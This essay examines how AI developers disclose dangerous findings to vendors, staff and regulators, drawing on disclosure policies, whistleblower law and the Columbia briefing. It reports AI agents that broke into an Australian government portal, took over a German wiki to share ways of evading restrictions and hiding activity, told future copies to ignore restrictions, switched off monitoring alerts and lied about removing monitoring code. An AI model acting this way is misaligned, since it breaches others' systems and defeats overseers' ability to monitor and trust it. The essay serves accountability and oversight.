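### What AI developers borrow from software security

Developers' procedures for such cases draw mostly on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which security researchers use when they find a flaw in someone else's software. The finder first privately tells the vendor, the company or volunteer that maintains the software. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a fix and distributes it. The two then publish the details, so defenders have the fix before most attackers know about the flaw. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinating body, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), or publish anyway.

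Many finders set a deadline for publication, because otherwise a vendor could leave an embarrassing flaw unfixed for years. A short deadline puts pressure on the vendor but may expose users who have no fix yet. Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide* reports that Anthropic will shorten its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting with those it reports to vendors in January 2027.

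OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for public disclosure. The company first reports a flaw privately to the vendor and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond. It may also report the flaw to government cyber agencies in the United States or abroad.

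All of this depends on someone reading the first message, and CISA itself has failed at that. In 2026 Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found CISA's internal access keys in a public code repository. Nine of his notification emails went unanswered. CISA learned of the problem on 15 May, when a reporter called. It later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". In July CISA and four allied agencies published guidance advising software vendors to keep vulnerability reports apart from customer support and to acknowledge each one within two or three business days. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) compares this guidance with CISA's own mistakes.

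The procedure fits badly when the finding is a dangerous capability, because no vendor can patch it. Chrome's maker can fix the two zero-days that Astra used in OpenAI's tests, but not Astra's ability to find more in other vendors' software. OpenAI can restrict Astra, but another company may train an equally capable model a few months later.

A capability has no patch date after which secrecy naturally ends. Everyone who runs software needs to prepare, and telling all of them means telling the public. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave selected partners early access so they could start repairs. That helps the partners and people who use their software, but a small hospital with its own unusual system gets no head start.

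Misbehaviour by a model is also an awkward fit for a rule that delays publication until there is a fix. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates "security vulnerabilities" from "behavioral flaws" in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of vulnerabilities, which it defines as problems that are reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, open to harmful use in the near term and technically feasible to fix. Most of what it finds about models' behaviour belongs in the other category. A tendency to hide mistakes, for instance, has no patch that a developer could release quickly, so waiting for a fix could delay publication indefinitely.

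### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The harm was minor. Neither OpenAI's review nor the government's early checks found any sign that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords.

On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case at a senator's request. Information Age, an Australian technology news site, used them to reconstruct how the warning moved through the government.

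OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then found that it could run commands on the Medicare statistics server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back.

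| Date in Australia | Event | Days since breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, find the email | 84 |
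| 14 September | They begin checking whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm it and take the portal offline at 6pm | 88 |
| 17 September | They brief the minister's advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears | 92 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It seems to have found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and test runs, up to 54 days later. It then took at least another 29 days to tell the website's owner. During that time, anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it. There is no evidence that anyone did, but OpenAI could not have told from its own records.

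OpenAI's disclosure policy may explain some of the wait and the choice of address. Under the policy, staff validate each finding and a security engineer reviews the report before it goes out. Staff generally follow the recipient's published procedure, which often means emailing a security address. This process is sensible when a researcher has noticed a flaw in code, but here OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw on a live government server. Services Australia needed a report of a break-in as early as possible so that it could check its logs.

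The email said an OpenAI model had got into the server, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it described this as a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The published timeline records no follow-up by OpenAI before 16 September, when Australia's digital intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), contacted the company's Australian team. If that team had phoned ASD on 10 September, ASD could have known five days sooner.

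Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email. That was quick by the standard that CISA and its allies recommend, since staff found it on the next business day. The inbox was for tips from strangers and worked about as well as it should for that purpose, but it was the wrong place to send this message.

The response that followed is harder to excuse. Staff started sorting the report on Friday afternoon but didn't begin validating the flaw until Monday. They confirmed it on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening. They still rated the incident "low" in impact, and news of it was slow to reach higher levels of government.

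The rating described the damage fairly, but it didn't reflect that a foreign company's AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to, which had never happened in Australia. A scale based on stolen records will give a low score to any such event that happens to end well. The novelty alone should have been a reason to escalate.

The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up earlier that year, heard on the same day as the prime minister's office. That was nine days after the email and four days after staff had confirmed the flaw. On 19 September, someone in Gallagher's office asked the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because the agency had focused on verifying and fixing the problem. The same person suggested sending the institute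 some advice on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

The prime minister's office couldn't have repaired the server, so its nine-day wait probably did little harm. The delay in telling the coordinator could have done more. The agent had already tried one other Australian body, and the coordinator, with a view across government, could have asked other agencies to check their logs.

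### The wiki incident

While OpenAI was still preparing or reviewing the Medicare email, outside researchers were finding another case that the company hadn't disclosed. Starting in late May 2026, agents had taken over DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board. They traded tips on completing technical tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their activity. Counts of their posts range from about 15,000 to nearly 20,000. The site had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

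A moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised AI agents. They connected it to OpenAI partly because about half the usernames appeared to refer to the company and much of the traffic came from Microsoft cloud servers of a kind that OpenAI sometimes uses. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* relays these details from Reuters.

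Von Arx, Byrd and their colleagues published on 4 September. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki incident weeks earlier but hadn't disclosed it publicly while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September but didn't immediately answer when Reuters asked why it had waited (The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026).

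Reuters also reported that some employees wanted to investigate closely but met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. An OpenAI spokesperson called the claim that its legal team discouraged an investigation "false" in Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. Outsiders can't settle that dispute from what either side has published.

OpenAI explained that it had classified the two incidents differently. It treated Hugging Face as a security incident, for which it had a standard procedure, and the wiki as an example of misalignment similar to others it had already shared. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction, because only the Hugging Face case had security consequences for another organisation. It adds that the European code of practice sets reporting deadlines for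 security breaches and serious harm, and that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly count as either.

The explanation makes the silence understandable but does less to justify it. Once OpenAI had classified the wiki as a research finding, no rule determined who should be told or when. But the agents were writing on someone else's public website, and a moderator was cleaning up after them. The agents were also sharing ways to escape the company's control. Regulators and other developers could use that evidence even if nobody had suffered a measurable loss. At least one outside expert, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, described the activity as attempted hacking, though OpenAI disagreed.

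Because outsiders made the discovery, the first public account was worse in two ways. Von Arx and her colleagues had only what the agents had written on the wiki. They said the models' written reasoning, which only OpenAI had access to, would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives. OpenAI had to comment on a report it hadn't seen, because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it in advance.

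The company also lost control of how people connected the two incidents. It said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in, but in a 9 September letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited the researchers' discovery of nearly 20,000 posts to argue that the "rogue operation" was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. A short notice in August could have explained the difference before anyone had reason to doubt it.

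### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with reports on six earlier incidents. The company conceded that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it could report several cases together, or had added them to the system card of a new model.

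The six cases support this. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates that include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so the public heard between 38 and 114 days after OpenAI did. In the most recent case, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model, describing its own work, had inserted instructions for later copies of itself to ignore its normal restrictions.

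Any employee can start the process by flagging a suspected case, and can ask the company to consider publishing it. Safety and alignment staff then investigate what happened and what they still don't know. They decide whether the case warrants publication, which facts the company can share, and whether anyone outside needs a private warning first. Outlook India's *You Are Freed* quotes much of this procedure.

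The staff put each case on one of three tracks. A case that is "ready for disclosure" needs little further work, and OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days. A case that needs a "minor investigation" gets 12 business days. The "larger investigation" track is for complex cases, especially those that involve outsiders. It has no fixed timetable, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports.

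OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. In larger cases it aims to do so as soon as possible, but it can hold the notice back for security reasons, such as when a model has found an unknown flaw in widely used software. Its security and legal duties to affected third parties take priority over the framework. If a report would identify another organisation, OpenAI intends to warn it beforehand, even when the model crossed no security boundary.

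OpenAI employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if investigators overrule them, Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that its framework favours openness even when nobody is sure how much an incident matters.

These rules improve on collecting cases for a system card. They allow twelve business days to tell the public, which is less than the 30 calendar days that American chemical companies have to tell their regulator. Any employee can start the process, so a manager can't prevent it just by not opening a file.

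The framework's biggest weakness is its third track. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have gone there (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The Medicare breach almost certainly would have too, and the wiki incident probably would have, since both involved someone else's website. The framework's deadlines therefore apply mainly to cases where outsiders have the least at stake.

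Affected organisations may need time to repair their systems, which is a good reason not to fix a date for publishing these cases. That reason doesn't apply to warning them privately. OpenAI could promise to call an affected organisation within, say, two days of finding evidence of a break-in, without revealing anything to attackers. If it had called within two days of recording the Medicare breach, Services Australia would have heard in mid-August.

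The other weakness is that OpenAI makes every decision, including on appeal. An employee who loses the appeal has no further step within the framework and would have to consider whistleblowing. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Some critics would prefer a legal duty. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events (Fortune, 2026).

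Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had, like OpenAI, reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Has OpenAI kept to its deadlines?

The most precisely dated case so far is a report OpenAI published on 20 October about two of its internal coding agents. One had turned off alerts from a system that monitors for misbehaviour. The other had removed monitoring code while moving a program, and later gave a false answer when asked about it. OpenAI detected each incident on the day it happened, 3 and 6 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026).

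The report came 12 business days after the first event was detected and 10 after the second, or 11 and 9 if 12 October, an American public holiday, doesn't count. Both cases fall within the limit for minor investigations but exceed the limit for cases that are ready for disclosure. In the first case, the report seems to have come near the end of the time allowed.

OpenAI also published before it understood what had happened. It said it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the agents' behaviour, and it was still assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). Early notices should go out at this stage so that other developers can check their own monitoring systems without waiting for an explanation.

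Still, this was an easy case, because OpenAI listed no affected outsiders and had no other organisation's schedule to consider. Outsiders also can't tell how often the company misses its deadlines, because the public doesn't see cases that investigators reject or leave open. OpenAI could fix this by publishing how many cases employees flag, how many it decides not to disclose and how many are overdue, without revealing details of any case.

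### When the framework met the Medicare breach

OpenAI announced the framework a week after its email to Services Australia, and the Medicare breach wasn't among the six incidents it disclosed. On the morning of 18 September, Australian time, a staffer in Gallagher's office read a news report about the announcement and wrote to McDonald. The report mentioned the limits of six and 12 business days. The staffer suggested finding out whether the breach fell into either category and whether OpenAI would make it public.

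At that point Gallagher's advisers had known for a day, but the prime minister's office still didn't know. A six-day limit counted from OpenAI's email would have run out that day. The real risk was probably smaller, because a breach of a government website belonged on the track without a deadline and OpenAI had said it would warn any organisation it was going to identify. But the staffer had only a news report to go on, and nothing in the released correspondence suggests that OpenAI had told the government whether or when it planned to publish.

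McDonald agreed to contact OpenAI and told someone in the minister's office that he would ask the company to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". The request is understandable, since his team was still checking OpenAI's account against the logs. Taken literally, though, it would have given the government a veto over the disclosure of a breach in its own system. Software researchers set disclosure deadlines to prevent that kind of veto.

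The prospect of publication may also have helped. Gallagher's team told the offices of the prime minister, the deputy prime minister and several other ministers the next day. The documents don't prove that the staffer's worry prompted this, because the minister had already asked for an urgent meeting on 17 September.

By 23 September, US time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had revealed the breach and said he had spoken to Sam Altman to express Australia's "extreme concern" (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*). The breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

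OpenAI could have avoided most of the alarm of 18 September by proposing a publication date in its first email and offering to postpone it if the repair took longer. The government would have known how long it had to brief its ministers, and the public would have had some assurance that the delay would end.

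## What do employees need to know?

An Australian minister's adviser learned of OpenAI's disclosure deadlines from the news, and a developer's employees can learn of a dangerous finding the same way. The company should tell them first, because they may have to change their work and some of them will know whether the finding is mistaken. Most findings also start with employees. When an engineer notices something worrying but can't yet prove it, whoever can act on it needs to hear about both the concern and the uncertainty.

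### Writing to staff

A company that tells its staff about a finding should explain what it knows, what changes in their work, who will decide what happens next and how to object. Suppose a company has a result like AISI's for Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts to attack a simulated network without defenders. The company should tell staff both the success count and that the network had no defenders. It should tell engineers not to run the model with internet access before Friday. It should also name the executive who will decide on Friday whether to lift the restriction, and the person collecting evidence for and against lifting it.

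If the company writes only that "leadership is reviewing the matter", an engineer whose own tests gave different results won't know whom to tell or how soon. A better message takes about a hundred words, so the company needn't wait for a full report to send it. The company should assume a reporter will read it too, so it should include the count and the restriction but leave out the steps of the attack.

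### Who sees Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes a redacted report on the risks of its models every three to six months and gives its staff a fuller version. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, at least 200 employees receive the full report, and everyone with the company's regular security clearance receives a version with minimal redactions. Previously, the company had promised the full report to everyone with that clearance. It said it made the change because some facts relevant to the risk are too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows.

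The policy has no rule for choosing the 200 people. This is a gap because Anthropic relies on them to object if the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the risk. They would be a weak check if most of them came from the teams whose work the report assesses.

Anthropic also collects staff criticism of weak methods and missing evidence in the reports, and sends it with each report to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Once they approve the report, the criticism goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. If the directors receive it in full, they can read an engineer's doubts without relying on a manager's summary.

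These reports come too late to be how employees first learn of a finding. They describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. When Anthropic decides that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis. OpenAI, by contrast, announced its doubts about Astra the day after it reached them. Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for telling staff about a single new result, so employees also need the short notice.

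### The Columbia briefing

In 2003 NASA engineers did get their finding to senior managers, but the managers missed the most important uncertainty in it. About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors had to work out whether hot gas could get into the wing when the shuttle returned. They had film of the impact but couldn't see the damage. NASA staff made three requests for pictures from military satellites or telescopes, and managers approved none of them.

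The team used a formula called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted that the foam would go right through them. The engineers discounted this result, partly because the formula had overestimated the damage in earlier tests.

Engineers at Boeing, one of the contractors, put this reasoning on a slide titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which the team presented on 24 January. They used "conservatism" to mean that the formula tended to predict too much damage. A busy manager would probably take the title to mean that the shuttle was safe.

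Nested bullet points followed the title. A warning that foam could do significant damage once it got through a tile's hard coating appeared in one of the lower ones. Near the bottom, another acknowledged that the flight conditions were "significantly outside of test database". The last line, in small type, gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, roughly the size of a small suitcase, and that of the test piece as 3 cubic inches, about the size of a hen's egg.

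That last line undermines the title. A formula that overestimates the damage from an egg-sized piece may not overestimate it for a piece with 640 times the volume. The slide also dealt only with tiles, but investigators later concluded that the foam had hit the carbon panels along the wing's front edge. Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of information, also criticized the slide for using "significant" or "significantly" five times, for things as different as a measurable effect in a test and damage that could kill the crew. The accident board printed his analysis in its report.

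Later that morning a manager summarised the analysis for the team running the mission. He said that the size of the debris and where it had hit were very uncertain, but that the analysis did not show the wing burning through. The chair, Linda Ham, checked that this meant no catastrophic damage, only some tiles to replace, and he agreed. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

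The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the foam had broken open the front edge of the wing. When its investigators fired foam at a real panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across. The board blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam. It thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at stake, and it criticised NASA for using slides instead of technical papers. It also judged that a rescue by a second shuttle would have been challenging but feasible if NASA had known about the damage early in the flight.

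### How the caveat disappeared

The warning got lost without anyone having to hide it. The engineers knew that their tests covered only small pieces, but they didn't include this limit in the conclusion in the slide's title. They listed it separately at the bottom, where anyone who read only the title would miss it.

The manager who briefed Ham then replaced a specific doubt with a general one. "There is a lot of uncertainty" is true of most engineering work, so she couldn't tell from it that this uncertainty could overturn the answer. Ham had to decide whether the foam was a danger to the flight or a repair job for later. "No burn-through" supported treating it as a repair job, but "our tests don't cover this" was left out because it didn't support either choice.

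Indirect uncertainty, meaning doubt about the quality of the evidence, is easy to lose when people summarize findings, because dropping a caveat about the test doesn't change any numbers. By contrast, if a manager shortens "between 11% and 60%" to "about 30%", somebody may notice the changed number.

The board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA's usual rule was to require proof that it was safe. This made things worse because a lack of evidence counted in favour of carrying on, and the managers had declined to get pictures that could have provided some. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it to the managers because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads.

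The best protection is to put the doubt in the conclusion and attach a request to it. The Boeing slide could have been titled "Our tests don't cover a strike this large, so we need photographs of the wing". A manager can't pass on that request without explaining the reason for it. An AI developer could do the same when reporting on a model that recognises tests. "Safety tests show low risk", followed by a footnote, will probably reach the chief executive as "low risk". "The model recognised our tests, so we need two weeks of monitored use before we can judge it" is much harder to shorten misleadingly. The engineers should also have the chance to see and correct the summary that goes to the decision-maker.

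### The right to warn

Rocha was worried about his chain of command. Many employees of AI developers have also had to worry about their contracts and shares. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously.

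Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report crimes, they argued, and many of the risks that concerned them weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

- not to forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with shares or other benefits that people have already earned;
- to provide an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
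- to let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the most contentious. A company could reasonably object that each employee would decide alone when the other routes had failed, and that one who judged wrongly might publish something dangerous. The signatories partly addressed this by accepting that employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and, once a proper anonymous route existed, should try it first. Their argument is strongest when an employee may tell only the people who have already dismissed the concern.

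*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how little protection American law then gave. Most states protect people from dismissal for disclosures in the public interest, but courts have required the employee to point to a particular law that the employer broke. Because there were few laws on dangerous AI, employees often had no such law to cite. The paper also quotes AI employees from an anonymous survey, one of whom expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels. A few quotations can't show how common that fear is, and the organisations behind the paper campaign for stronger protection.

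Their answer to the worry about trade secrets is more persuasive. An employee can report that a model is dangerous without revealing how the company trained it. If proving the danger does require revealing a trade secret, federal law already lets people disclose that secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer.

### What the companies allow now

Anthropic now promises not to impose contract terms that would discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. OpenAI has dropped the agreements that, according to Wilson and colleagues, employees felt they had to sign to keep their shares.

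Anthropic's staff can also report suspected breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient outside the responsible officer's chain of command. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that employees could now also make informal inquiries about possible breaches. This helps when evidence is uncertain, because employees can ask a question without accusing anyone. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) stresses that the channel covers only breaches of the scaling policy. Employees who think the policy itself is too weak can't use the channel to report that concern. This limit matters more now that Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

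OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) lets staff report any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm, including insufficient safeguards and new risks from a model's abilities. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention. OpenAI wants staff to start with ordinary discussion, but they can go to the compliance team at any time or use an anonymous line. They may also go to regulators or Congress without telling the company first, but OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

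OpenAI handles a safety concern less formally than a report of misconduct. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may refer the concern to senior leadership or a board committee. The policy sets no deadline for this review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation.

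### The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported on emails in which two OpenAI employees had warned senior managers about safety testing. *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, summarizes that report. The employees believed the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Managers told staff to finish the tests as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees later said the company hadn't added the extra safeguards.

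OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, which makes the warning look prescient. But Sözcü doesn't date the emails or include a reply from OpenAI, so its account can't show that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in.

If the account is right, OpenAI's managers had the warning in writing and put the schedule first, unlike NASA's Ham, who never grasped the doubt about the test data. The company's process for safety concerns would catch a misunderstanding like Ham's much better than a decision to put the schedule first. Reviewers of such a decision who asked whether the right people had enough information could answer yes and close the case.

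Someone who isn't responsible for the release date should decide such cases. OpenAI already allows the compliance team to refer a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It could make the referral automatic whenever an employee warns that a test lacks adequate monitoring and managers decide to continue anyway.

Another remedy is a right to stop work. Wilson and colleagues point out that American aviation employees can refuse work they reasonably believe would break safety rules. OpenAI protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but running a poorly monitored test may not count as misconduct if no law or company policy forbids it.

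### California's protection for whistleblowers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's labour code, as well as requiring developers to report to the state. It applies to developers of the most capable models and has been in force since 1 January 2026.

A developer may not stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem, and may not punish the employee for doing so. This protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk here means one that could, in a single incident,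 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The "reasonable cause" standard suits preliminary findings because the employee needs grounds for believing there is a danger but doesn't have to prove it. If the employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

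Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The standard for using it is lower still: a good-faith belief that the information indicates such a danger or a violation, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the actions it has taken, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). It must also give officers and directors a quarterly summary. Monthly updates make it harder to leave a report unread, and the quarterly summary gives the board a chance to notice that several people have reported the same problem.

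The law's main weakness is that it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer who trains models and happens to find the same evidence may not, and neither may a contractor. The law also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press. But as OpenAI explains to its staff, EU law may protect a public disclosure if the authorities failed to act in time, or if the employee reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent.

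Anthropic's staff may have gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Federal securities law forbids public companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The law could protect an employee who believed Anthropic had misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who only thought the model was dangerous.

All these laws depend on the employee coming forward. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which worried staff at a leading developer don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper proposes that a government agency interview employees regularly, as happens in nuclear security and aviation. When asked, an engineer might well mention a doubt that seemed too weak to report to a hotline.

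### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and explained why on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post received more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

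Coxon's warning was a forecast, not a report of an incident or a broken rule. He based it on competition between AI companies and on models that are getting harder to monitor. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", but also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

No formal channel suited that. Anthropic's reporting process deals with breaches of its policy. California's law requires a specific danger, and his job may not have made him a covered employee. Neither channel could have gotten several companies to coordinate and perhaps pause, as he wanted. Public argument is the right place for a forecast like this, as long as listeners don't mistake it for a secret test result.

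Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to make his statement. They vest after six months and he left after four, though Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still holds shares in OpenAI. Employees shouldn't have to resign to raise such concerns, and at Anthropic they may not always need to. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. His reply gave outsiders confirmation from someone still working on the problem at Anthropic, which the resignation alone couldn't provide.

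### How many people should see the evidence?

Wide access makes it more likely that someone will catch a mistake, but also that someone will leak. Suppose each reader of a risk report has a 1% chance of spotting a serious flaw in it, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking it in any given week. If readers act independently, the chances are as follows.

| Readers | Someone spots the flaw | Someone leaks within a week |
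| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 87% | 2% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 39% |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The benefit of extra readers levels off while the risk of a leak keeps growing, which supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the full report. This argument is weaker if the 200 readers all think alike, because people from one team tend to miss the same flaws.

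Spies and disloyal insiders are another reason to limit employees' access to information. In 2024, Anthropic set out plans for several clearance levels and for separating sensitive information, so that one compromised account or employee could expose less of it.

But separation also stops people from putting evidence together. Wilson and colleagues describe ten Boeing employees who went public after an earlier whistleblower died. Each had seen safety hazards, but they hadn't known about one another and so couldn't show how widespread the problems were. At an AI developer, one team might discover that a model recognises tests while another finds gaps in the monitoring of its real use. Either finding might look manageable, but together they mean the company doesn't know how the model behaves.

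A company can reduce this conflict by sharing conclusions and doubts more widely than methods. It can tell nearly all employees that a model passed its safety tests but often detected that it was being tested. Far fewer employees need the test questions or the methods for bypassing a filter.

Staff anxiety is a weaker reason for secrecy, though bad news will upset some people and a few may resign. Some employees were already worried, and told Axios in November that unreleased models were too dangerous. If the company withheld the evidence, their colleagues would have to judge the danger from an anonymously sourced news story. If they knew what the tests had found and what result would make the company stop, they would either worry less or have better reason to worry.

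## What must regulators be told, and how soon?

Employees can repeat a doubtful test, but a regulator usually has to judge it from whatever the company sends. A notice to a regulator therefore needs more detail than a public statement. It also has to arrive while the regulator can still act on it. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report to officials, but most of these duties begin only after something has gone wrong, so a company can often keep a worrying test result to itself for months without breaking any of these laws.

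### What a notice should contain

A public statement can say that a model may be able to attack company networks and that the developer has restricted it. A regulator has to decide whether to send its own testers, warn hospitals or order a halt. For that it needs:

- **Raw results.** From "3 successes in 10 attempts", the regulator's staff can work out a range of about 11% to 60%. They can't work out anything from "significant capability".
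- **Test conditions.** These include whether the target had defenders, how much computing power the model could use, whether its safeguards were switched on and whether it recognised the test.
- **Confidence.** The company should give a rough probability that the danger is real and the main reason it might be wrong.
- **Affected systems.** The regulator should know who can use the model, whether it has internet access and which outside computers it has reached.
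- **Safeguards in place.** The company should list what it has already restricted and what it is still running.
- **A named contact.** This should be someone who will answer the phone that day and has permission to discuss the evidence.

The legal minimum is much shorter. According to the text of California's SB 53 reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database, a critical safety incident report must include four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act requires the same four, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. A short form is quick to fill in, which helps if the deadline is tight, but an official reading one can't tell how sure the company is or whom to call.

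Regulators also need to know about the cases that a company doesn't publish. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both numbers count the same kind of event, anyone relying on the public reports would have underestimated the frequency by a factor of about three. The numbers may not be comparable, since a company and a prosecutor can easily disagree about what "lost control" means, but a regulator with the full list could check.

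### Continuing reports and incident reports

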